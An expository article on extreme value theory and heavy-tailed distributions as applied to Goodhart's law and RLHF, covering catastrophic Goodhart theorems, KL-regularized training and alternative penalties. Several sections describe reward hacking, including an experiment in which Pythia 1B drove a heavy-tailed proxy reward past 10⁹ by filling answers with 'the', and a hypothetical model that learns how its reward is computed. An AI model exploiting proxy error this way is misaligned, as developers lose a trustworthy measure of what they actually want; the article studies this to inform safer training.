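# Extreme value theory and heavy tails in AI alignment and risk estimation

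## How the largest of many samples behaves

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest of many random quantities, such as the highest tide in a century or the largest claim an insurer will face. Its early users were mostly civil engineers, because a sea wall may have to withstand water higher than any yet measured.

Two arguments about AI now depend on how the largest of many samples behaves. The first is about training, where developers select model outputs that score well on an imperfect measure of what they want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the result of selecting very hard depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. The second is about testing, where a developer who has tried a few thousand queries wants to know how often the model will misbehave over billions.

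### Three possible limits

Take n independent draws from the same distribution. Write F(x) for the probability that one draw is at most x, and F̄(x) = 1 − F(x) for the probability that it exceeds x, the tail function. The largest draw is at most x only if every draw is, and because the draws are independent the probabilities multiply:

P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

In practice, F is estimated from data, and raising the estimate to the power n magnifies small errors in it, as Coles (2001) points out in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*. Suppose an analyst estimates that 99.9% of draws fall below some level when the true figure is 99.95%. The estimate implies a 37% chance that the maximum of a thousand draws stays below that level, but the true chance is 61%.

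The alternative is to ask how F(x)ⁿ behaves for large n, whatever F may be. It goes to zero at every x below the top of the distribution's range, which is uninformative, so statisticians rescale the maximum Mₙ by subtracting a constant bₙ and dividing by a positive constant aₙ, both of which may change with n. If some choice of constants makes (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converge to a non-degenerate limit (one that does not put all its probability on a single point), that limit belongs to one of three types, Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. Fisher and Tippett stated this result, the central theorem of the subject, in *Limiting Forms of the Frequency Distribution of the Largest or Smallest Member* (1928). Boris Gnedenko gave the first rigorous proof in 1943 and worked out which distributions lead to which limit.

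One formula, the generalised extreme value distribution, covers all three types:

G(z) = exp{ −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) }

The formula applies wherever the inner bracket is positive. The parameter μ sets the location, and σ sets the scale. The shape parameter ξ determines the type, which is Fréchet when ξ is positive and reversed Weibull when ξ is negative. As ξ goes to zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp{ −exp(−(z − μ)/σ) }. A Fréchet tail falls like a power of z, a Gumbel tail falls exponentially, and a reversed Weibull distribution has a finite upper limit.

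Few types of limiting distribution are possible because the maximum of n × k draws is also the maximum of k maxima, each taken over n draws. For large n, both descriptions must agree, so raising the limiting distribution function G to the power k can only shift and stretch it. The generalised extreme value family is the only one with this property.

Each type has a simple example, and in each the algebra takes one line.

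- Exponential draws have F(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Subtract log n from the maximum, and F(z + log n)ⁿ = (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)). This is the Gumbel distribution.
- Pareto draws with exponent 2 have F̄(x) = x^(−2) for x above 1. Divide the maximum by √n, and the probability becomes (1 − z^(−2)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−z^(−2)). This is a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 1/2. In general a power tail with exponent α gives ξ = 1/α.
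- Uniform draws between 0 and 1 have F(x) = x. Subtract 1 from the maximum and multiply by n, and for negative z the probability is (1 + z/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^z. This is a reversed Weibull distribution with ξ = −1.

Some distributions fail the theorem's condition. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), a machine-learning paper that uses the theorem to study classifiers, gives the Bernoulli distribution as an example. A Bernoulli draw is either 0 or 1, so the maximum of many draws is almost certainly 1, and its distribution still collapses to a single point however it is rescaled.

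### Draws above a high threshold

A maximum keeps one number from each batch and discards the rest, including values that may be larger than the maximum of some other batch. When the full data are available it is usually better to pick a high threshold u and keep every draw above it. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, gave a method of this kind for estimating the chance of future very large observations, under a condition that all common continuous distributions satisfy. The underlying result is that, for large u, the amount by which a draw overshoots the threshold follows approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

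P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σᵤ). ξ is the same as in the limit for the maximum, but the scale σᵤ depends on the threshold. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Pickands with proving that this approximation holds if and only if the rescaled maximum has one of the three limits, and Balkema and de Haan with proving the same result for ξ ≥ 0.

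The types differ most visibly in scale. A draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1 that passes a threshold exceeds it by 1 on average, whether the threshold is 10 or 100. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the average overshoot equals the threshold, so draws above 100 average 200.

Extrapolation is then a matter of substitution. If a fraction ζ of draws exceeds u, the level that one draw in m exceeds is

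x = u + (σᵤ/ξ)((mζ)^ξ − 1)

or u + σᵤ log(mζ) when ξ is zero. Nothing in the formula stops m from being far larger than the number of draws anyone has made, which is its attraction for forecasts of rare behaviour and also its danger.

### Heavy tails and the single large draw

The selection argument uses a different classification of tails, which only partly matches the three limits. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. Equivalently, no decreasing exponential bounds the tail function F̄(x). The Pareto and the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal) are heavy-tailed. All distributions that don't meet the definition are light-tailed, including the normal and the exponential.

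A slightly stricter property does most of the work in proofs. A distribution of positive quantities is subexponential if, for two independent draws,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows

The 2 appears in the definition because, for large x, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is nearly twice the chance that a given one does. The definition therefore requires the sum to exceed x about as often as the larger draw alone does. Two moderate draws can also add up to more than x, but their share of the probability tends to 0 as x grows. The same holds for any fixed number of draws, with n in place of 2, and Foss, Korshunov and Zachary call this the principle of a single big jump. For quantities that can also be negative, such as errors, they add the smoothness requirement that F̄(x + y)/F̄(x) tend to 1 as x grows, for every fixed y. They consider all heavy-tailed distributions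 that are not subexponential to be pathological.

The sum of two Pareto draws with exponent 2 is much more likely to exceed 200 because of one very large draw than because of two moderately large ones. The chance that one of them exceeds 200 alone is about 5 in 100,000, while the chance that both exceed 100 is 1 in 100 million. When two exponential draws sum to more than 20, a single draw exceeds 20 in fewer than one case in ten, and the two draws typically contribute more evenly. Foss and colleagues show the same change within one family of distributions, with tail function exp(−x^α). When the sum of two draws is large, one draw supplies nearly all of it for α = 0.5, every division is equally likely for α = 1, and each draw supplies about half for α = 2.

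The principle concerns sums that are unusually large for their number of terms. In an ordinary sum of very many heavy-tailed draws, the largest draw can be a small part of the total. For example, a million Pareto draws with exponent 2 add up to about two million, and the largest is typically on the order of a thousand. In real data, the largest values can make up a much greater share. Smith and Weissman describe 393 insurance claims by a multinational oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total, and the ten largest made up 55%.

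### Heavy-tailed does not mean Fréchet

A Fréchet limit requires a tail that behaves like a power of x, and every such tail is heavy, but not every heavy-tailed distribution has a Fréchet limit. The lognormal is heavy-tailed because its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, but the tail also falls faster than any power, and the maximum has a Gumbel limit, as it does for normal or exponential draws. A distribution with a Gumbel limit may therefore be heavy-tailed or not. It may even have an upper bound, since Smith and Weissman construct a bounded distribution with a Gumbel limit.

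The table gives the value x that one in n draws exceeds on average, which solves F̄(x) = 1/n. The maximum of n draws has about a 63% chance of exceeding this value.

| Distribution | Tail | Limit of the maximum | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard normal | light | Gumbel | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | light | Gumbel | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Standard lognormal | heavy | Gumbel | about 22 | about 116 |
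| Pareto, exponent 2 | heavy | Fréchet | about 32 | 1,000 |

Going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the normal figure by about half, doubles the exponential one, and multiplies the lognormal figure by roughly five and the Pareto figure by about 32. At 1,000 draws the two heavy-tailed figures are still fairly close, so a sample of that size gives little indication of how far apart they will be at a million.

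The limiting distributions can be misleading at any realistic sample size. For normal draws, the gap between the true distribution of the maximum and its Gumbel limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so going from a thousand draws to a million only halves it. Fisher and Tippett noted that the normal approaches its limit "with extreme slowness" and proposed a better approximation for finite n, a member of the family with ξ slightly different from zero. For normal maxima the best-fitting ξ is negative, which implies an upper bound that the normal distribution does not have. For lognormal maxima it is positive, and Smith and Weissman's formula gives roughly 0.22 for a thousand standard lognormal draws, 0.17 for a million and still about 0.12 for a trillion. An analyst who fits lognormal maxima will therefore find what looks like a power law, and this appearance will fade only slowly as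 the number of draws grows.

### Judging a tail from data

Quantile plots are the simplest tool. The analyst sorts the observations and plots them against the values that a reference distribution would predict for the same ranks. A straight line means a good fit. Against an exponential reference, a curve that keeps steepening at the top suggests a heavy tail, and one that bends downwards suggests a light tail. However, the top of the plot matters most and contains the fewest points, so one outlier can change its shape.

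The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill introduced in 1975, puts a number on the tail. Sort the data from the largest, x₍₁₎, downwards, choose how many of the top values to use, k, and compute

H = (1/k)(log x₍₁₎ + … + log x₍ₖ₎) − log x₍ₖ₊₁₎

If the tail is a power law with exponent α, the logarithm of a draw's ratio to the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α = ξ, so H estimates ξ. But H is positive whenever the top values differ, even if ξ = 0. For example, a million exponential draws give an H of about 0.18 when it is computed from the top 10,000 values and about 0.10 from the top 100. Analysts therefore plot H against k and look for a range of k where H is roughly constant.

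Kwa and colleagues applied both tools to reward models, the networks that score a language model's outputs during training. The results for one sample, 30,000 sequences of random tokens, were inconclusive: the exponential plot had an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, while the Hill estimate was consistent with a light one. For another sample, they took a Hill plot that never settled as an absence of evidence for heavy tails. This is a sound argument against a power law but a weak one against a lognormal, which is also heavy-tailed. In a million lognormal draws, the Hill estimate falls from about 0.34 for the top 10,000 to 0.24 for the top 100, much as it does for an exponential. For the sample with the unsettled Hill plot, the quantile plots are better evidence, and they also pointed to a light tail.

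Each of these methods needs a threshold, which the theory does not determine. A low threshold includes ordinary data to which the limit does not apply, and a high one leaves too few points. In Coles's example of 48 years of daily rainfall, a diagnostic plot seemed to settle only above 60, which rainfall exceeded on just six days. Coles settled for a threshold of 30, which rainfall exceeded on 152 of 17,531 days. Even with that many points, the 95% interval for ξ ran from 0.019 to 0.418, or from a nearly exponential tail to a power law with exponent about 2.4. The estimate of the level that rainfall exceeds once in a hundred years was 106, with an interval from 82 to 186. Coles regards such intervals as lower bounds on the real uncertainty, because they assume that the fitted model remains correct beyond the data.

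A language model that reads a limited length of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Under that definition, whether a reward model's errors have a heavy tail depends partly on how far selection can reach into that range.

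## Selecting hard on a measure with independent error

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how hard one can select on a measure before it fails, or how much of the original goal is still achieved.

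The mathematical treatment starts from U = V + X, where U is the proxy a developer can measure, V is the true utility the developer wants, and X is the error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) applies this equation to an AI that writes proposals for alignment research. In that example, V is the real quality of a proposal, U is the rating a person gives it, and X is the error in that rating.

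The mildest of the several effects named after Goodhart is that the outputs scoring highest on a proxy are rarely the best ones. Suppose the proxy score is V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent and normal with mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 3. Among a million outputs, the one with the highest proxy score has an expected V of about 2.4, while the highest V is about 4.9. A developer who selects the top scorer gets about half of the possible gain, but that output is still far better than average.

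The shortfall in this example is regressional Goodhart. An output with a very high score probably got a lucky error, so its V is lower than its score suggests. Extremal Goodhart is a different problem, in which hard selection reaches unusual outputs where the ordinary relation between proxy and goal may not hold. Kwa and Thomas studied the regressional form to find out whether lucky errors alone can cancel the whole benefit of selection.

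### The premises and the conclusion

Their argument has three premises.

1. Selection works like conditioning. The developer receives a random output from among those with U ≥ t, and a higher t means harder selection.
2. X and V are independent.
3. X is subexponential, and V has a finite mean and a tail lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖF̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these premises, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. The selected outputs have very high scores but are, on average, no better than outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5 and call it catastrophic Goodhart.

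An output with true utility v passes the threshold t only if its error is at least t − v, which has probability F̄_X(t − v). Conditioning on passing therefore multiplies the density of V at v by this probability, up to a constant. For a heavy-tailed error, the probability barely changes with v. If the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with exponent 3, an output with V = 2 is only about 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100 than an output with V = 0. With normal error of the same variance, it is more than 10²⁸ times as likely to pass.

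A full proof also has to deal with cases where V takes unusual values. Kwa and colleagues choose a function h(t) that grows without limit but much more slowly than t, and use it to divide the range of V into four regions.

- **V below −h(t).** Such values are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** Nearly all of the probability lies here. F̄_X(t − v) is almost constant across the region, so the distribution of V keeps its shape.
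- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** V and X would both have to be fairly large, and the principle of a single big jump makes that combination negligible.
- **V above t − h(t).** V would have to reach the threshold almost unaided, and its lighter tail makes this much less likely than one large error.

The third premise has an extra factor of t because outputs in the last region have a V of about t. Their share of the selected outputs must therefore shrink faster than 1/t for their contribution to the average V to approach zero.

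Theorem 6 is the converse. If F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) → 0, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit for any V that has a finite mean and no upper bound. The condition holds for normal errors and implies a tail lighter than every exponential. The result follows because, for any level c, an output with V below c needs an error above t − c to be selected, whereas an error of t − c − 1 is enough for any output with V above c + 1. As t grows, the probability of an error above t − c becomes negligible relative to that of an error above t − c − 1, so the share of selected outputs with V below c goes to zero.

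Exponential errors are an intermediate case that neither theorem covers. The ratio in Theorem 6 is constant for these errors, and harder selection eventually stops raising expected V. For a standard normal V and an exponential error with variance 3, expected V levels off at about 0.58. An error that is light-tailed in the usual sense can therefore still limit how much selection raises expected V.

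### The contrast in numbers

When V is standard normal and X is independent of it, E[V | U ≥ t] equals the density of U at t divided by the probability that U exceeds t. The table uses this formula to compare two kinds of error with variance 3, normal and Student-t with three degrees of freedom. Both proxies have a correlation of 0.5 with V.

| Threshold t | Share passing, normal error | Expected V, normal error | Share passing, Student-t error | Expected V, Student-t error |
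| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 11% | 0.86 | 7% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 1.4 | 1% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.6 | 1 in 900 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁵⁴⁵ | 25 | 1 in 900,000 | 0.03 |

For large t, expected V is close to t/4 with normal error and 3/t with Student-t error. At a threshold of 2.5, the two proxies perform about equally well, so a developer who kept the top tenth of outputs would see no sign of a problem. Expected V under Student-t error also peaks at roughly this threshold.

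The bottom row exaggerates the contrast, because nobody could find an output that scores 100 under normal error. A fairer comparison holds the selection rate fixed. If the developer keeps one output in 900,000, expected V is about 2.5 with normal error and 0.03 with Student-t error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar divide for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the expected goal rises to a plateau as selection tightens. With power-law error, it rises, then falls back to the average of the unselected outputs. The proxy and goal also become negatively correlated among the selected outputs, so the worst outputs that pass tend to have the highest scores. This happens because a poor output needs a larger error to pass, and a power-law error overshoots by an amount proportional to the level it had to reach.

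They derive from this a rule of thumb that keeping a smaller fraction of outputs than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to justify keeping only the top 14%, while keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is so strict partly because the goal is bounded, which leaves little to gain once selection has removed most of the poor outputs.

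For lognormal error, they had only numerical results, in which the expected value of the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. They warned that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 implies that any second rise must end, because the lognormal is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail.

### When true utility also has a heavy tail

If V has the heavier tail by a sufficient margin, Theorem 5 applies with V and X exchanged. The average error among the selected outputs returns to its average across all outputs, and V accounts for nearly all of a high score. When the two tails are equally heavy, a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X.

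Small differences in scale can then matter a great deal. Kwa and Thomas consider densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), for which halving the scale of V is enough to return expected V to its value before selection. Power laws are less sensitive to scale. With exponent 3, halving the scale of V reduces the share of selected outputs that score highly because of V from one in two to one in nine, and expected V still grows in proportion to t.

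The error can also have the heavier tail without meeting the third premise. If V and X have power-law tails with exponents a and b, outputs with V near t contribute an amount of order t^(1 + b − a) to the average. For b = 3 and a = 3.5, this contribution grows like √t. Nearly every selected output is then ordinary, but a few are so good that the average rises without limit. The contribution shrinks to zero as t grows only if a is greater than b + 1.

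El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation among top scorers becomes negative whenever the error has the heavier power-law tail. However, the constant in their formula has the sign they give it only when the exponents differ by more than one, the same boundary as in Theorem 5. The negative correlation can also require very strong selection. In one of their examples, where the exponents differ by 3.5, it appeared only when selection reached about one in four million.

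Kwa and Thomas do not know whether the value of real alignment plans has a heavy tail. They advise making the rating error light-tailed, which is safe in either case if the other premises hold.

### Errors that depend on true utility

Independence is the hardest premise to defend. A review posted beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in unfamiliar domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more lifelike dummies than humans. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Neither failure resembles random noise added to the true value.

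Kwa and Thomas call independence a strong assumption. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, which would link the spread of X to that of V. They also note that training a model by gradient descent differs from conditioning on a high score.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how selection can fail when the error is dependent. They drew 100,000 variants of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a proxy that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they are shown. Across all variants, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with the true score. But the variant with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best true score was 56,539. The model is artificial, but the failure comes from a wrong assumption about users, which is a more familiar mistake than an unlucky draw.

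A light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of V does not guarantee a good outcome, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but exactly zero otherwise. If X had variance 4 everywhere, expected V would grow like t/5. The counterexample differs only in making the proxy more accurate for very good and very bad outputs. An output with V above 1 now gets no help from error, so it is far less likely to reach a high threshold than an ordinary output with a large error. Almost all the selected outputs therefore have V between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0, but it is 1, because the best outputs in that range need the least error. Expected V stays bounded in either case.

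Dependence between X and V can also make selection harmful. If they are independent, E[V | U ≥ t] can never be lower than E[V], because for any fixed error x the condition becomes V ≥ t − x, which cannot lower the average of V. This guarantee fails without independence. For example, let V have density ½e^(−|v|), and let the error be zero when V ≥ 0. When V is negative, let the error be V² + |V| or −(V² + |V|) with equal probability. The error averages zero at every V, yet an output with V = −10 scores 100 half of the time. Without error, a score of at least 100 requires V ≥ 100, which is so improbable that nearly every output scoring at least 100 has V ≤ −10.

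El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected value of the goal can fall to minus infinity even when the error also has the same variance at every level of the goal. In their construction, the error's tail gets heavier as the goal's value falls, so harder selection favours worse outputs.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked through two kinds of dependence. In one, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, and for large t expected V is approximately

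t × (Var V + c)/(Var V + Var X + 2c)

They assume that V has a larger variance than X, which guarantees that this is positive. V then grows without limit even though its correlation with U among the selected outputs approaches zero, a combination they call benign Goodhart. If X has the larger variance, the result can be negative. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 3 and their covariance is −1.5, expected V is about −50 at t = 100. Hard selection never reverses the relation between U and V in a jointly normal model, so in this case they are also negatively correlated among ordinary outputs, which an ordinary sample would reveal.

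Their other case combines an exponential V with a Pareto error, arranged so that large errors occur mainly when V is close to zero. For large t, expected V is approximately (η/t)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is the exponent of the error's density, so it falls towards its minimum of zero. With η = 1, expected V is 1 before selection. At t = 100, it is about one ten-thousandth if b = 3 and one hundred-millionth if b = 5. The lighter tail (b = 5) gives the worse result, the reverse of what we would expect if V and the error were independent. However, the example does not show that lighter tails are harmful in general, because raising b also changes the dependence, so that an error of a given size goes with a smaller V.

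### Strong, weak and catastrophic

Papers define strong and weak Goodhart differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong if the expected goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum. By this definition, the catastrophic Goodhart of Theorem 5 is weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used the correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers, calling Goodhart weak if the correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. Under their definition, independent power-law error can produce strong Goodhart even though the expected goal never drops below its starting value.

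*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) considers strong Goodhart, including a fall in the true goal's expected value, a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences leave many dimensions along which the error can grow. It adds that nobody can know the error's tail in advance, since nobody can write down the true goal, and concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but heavy tails alone do not support the prediction of harm. If the error is independent, selection does not lower the true goal's average value, however heavy the error's tail. To predict a fall, one must show that large errors tend to go with bad outputs.

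Some readers of the original posts disliked the word "catastrophic" for a similar reason. One commented that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They also argued that alignment training has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than before. For a superintelligent system, they added, a random outcome could be a global catastrophe. How bad the result is therefore depends on E[V], the average before selection, which the theorem takes as given.

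## Heavy-tailed error when training is held close to a base model

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than by discarding every output below a threshold. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model's score is the proxy U, and its error X comes from limited data, human bias and anything else that makes the score differ from what people want.

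The scores are most reliable for answers like those the reward model learned from. Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving away from its base policy, the model as it stood before this stage. (A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs.) The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and a base policy Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

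where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that gives only the top 1% of the base policy's outputs, in their original proportions, lies log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats away. Training maximises the average of U minus β times this divergence, and a smaller β allows more optimisation.

### A large gain at almost no cost

The formula weights each logarithm by P(y), so an output that the trained policy rarely produces adds little to the total, even if the base policy would produce it a million times less often. Kwa and colleagues use this in Theorem 1 to show that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any mean reward and any positive KL divergence, some distribution has a higher mean reward and a lower KL divergence from the base policy.

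The proof constructs one. Pick a constant c and a threshold t. Scale up all outcomes above t by a common factor until their total probability is c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. The outcomes above t average more than t, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most

(c/t) × log(1/F̄(t))

A heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential. For any small a > 0, F̄(t) therefore exceeds e^(−at) at some very large t. At that t, −log F̄(t) < at, so the KL divergence from the base model is less than ca. We can make this divergence as small as we like by choosing a small enough a.

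The table shows this for a Pareto distribution with tail function t^(−3) and c = 10. The mean rises by about 15 because outcomes above t average 1.5t.

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | Rise in mean | KL cost (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

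The same rise is far more expensive for a light-tailed reward. For any s > 0, the rise in the mean is at most

D/s + (1/s) log E[e^(s(U − μ))]

where μ is the base mean and the expectation is under the base policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this inequality to show that a normal reward with standard deviation σ can rise by at most σ√(2D). Raising a standard normal mean by 15 therefore costs 15²/2 = 112.5 nats. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the cheapest way costs about 12.

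### What the penalty does control

Theorem 2 applies to any light-tailed quantity. A bound on the KL divergence also bounds the quantity's mean, and any rise in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This follows from the inequality above because the expectation in it is finite for some positive s when the upper tail is light. With a heavy upper tail, the expectation is infinite for every positive s.

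Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model writes by appending one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Suitable next-token probabilities can therefore produce any reweighting of finished texts, and the token-by-token divergences add up to the divergence between the new and base distributions of texts. Together, the theorems imply that if V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the base policy and an expected V no higher than the base policy's. This holds even if X and V are not independent.

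Theorem 4 gives the favourable case, and it does require independence. The policy that maximises average U minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor splits:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

If V and X are independent under the base policy, they stay independent after the reweighting, and V has the same distribution it would have with an error-free proxy. If V is unbounded, its expected value grows without limit as β falls.

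The error still uses up part of the divergence. If V and X are normal with variances 1 and 3, three quarters of the divergence goes into raising X, and a budget of 8 nats raises V by 2 instead of the 4 it would gain without error.

Kwa and colleagues state Theorem 4 for all light-tailed errors, but their argument works only if the average of exp(X/β) is finite for every positive penalty weight β, where X is the error. If X is exponential with mean 1, this average is infinite when β is 1 or less, and no optimal policy exists. The average is finite for every β when the error has lighter tails than every exponential, as a normal error does.

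### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorem 1 proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would reach one. With a heavy-tailed reward, the training objective has no maximum, and the policies close to the base are only one of many families that score well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case V might grow too.

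They are more pessimistic about two other set-ups. Some developers adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, which caps V, but U can still rise through increasingly extreme errors. Others might maximise a bounded function of the average reward, minus the penalty. Once that function is nearly flat, reducing the divergence raises the objective more than improving the answers does, and V returns to its base level.

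Another objection is that training would either miss the extreme outputs or expose them. A model learns from outputs it has produced, and an output with a base probability of one in a billion would probably never appear in ten million samples. If it did appear, and its reward were large enough to change the model, developers could spot it as an outlier. This is a strong objection to the extreme rows of the table under current training methods. It would fail for a model that worked out how its reward is computed and produced the extreme output without having tried it before. Inspection after training is less reliable. In the last row of the table, someone who reads 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

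Training can also approach extreme rewards gradually. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using a reward model to represent true utility. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later answers consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. The experiment demonstrates the failure but doesn't show that it is hard to detect, since anyone checking the rewards or the text would have noticed it.

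### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward, for instance by clipping it. If U stays within a range of width w, a policy at divergence D can raise the average of U by at most w√(D/2), which goes to zero as D does. Clipping would have prevented the runaway rewards in the "the" experiment, but it distorts the goal if real value has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would not be trained to account for the full size of very large gains or losses if its developers clipped the profits it learns from.

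Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the probability ratio:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(y) (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the mean of X to at most its base standard deviation times √χ². This holds for any error with finite variance, even if heavy-tailed. In the Pareto example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so it rises as the KL divergence falls. Shifting the mean by 15 always requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

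Because V = U − X, the inequality also guarantees that true utility rises by at least the rise in U minus √χ² times the standard deviation of X, even if V and X are dependent. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. They apply the divergence to the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, because a small change in action probabilities can lead to very different situations. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. It beat penalties on action probabilities in all four, and chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the choice of penalty strength.

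*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about training directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. It proves that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting and offers a chi-squared version that requires changing one line of the standard algorithm.

The Rényi divergence of order α covers both cases. It approaches KL as α falls to 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that capping this divergence at any order α above 1 limits the rise in average reward if the tails are sub-Weibull, meaning that they fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/k)^θ) for some positive k and θ. Some heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws and the lognormal do not. For power laws, a generalisation of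 Cauchy–Schwarz gives a weaker guarantee, bounding the rise whenever the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). For a tail with exponent 1.5, that requires α above 3.

The same paper tests these penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one, not used in training, as a stand-in for true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the proxy scores to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping their signs. Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

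Tail shape may not explain the whole difference. Raising a score of 3 to the eighth power gives 6,561, and with β fixed at 1, the KL penalty is very small compared with such rewards. A Rényi penalty is also stronger than a KL penalty with the same β.

Best-of-n requires no training. The developer draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No output becomes more than n times as likely as before, so in the Pareto example a best-of-1,000 policy would exceed t = 1,000 at most once in a million answers. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the base policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that, under their tail assumption, the average proxy reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ).

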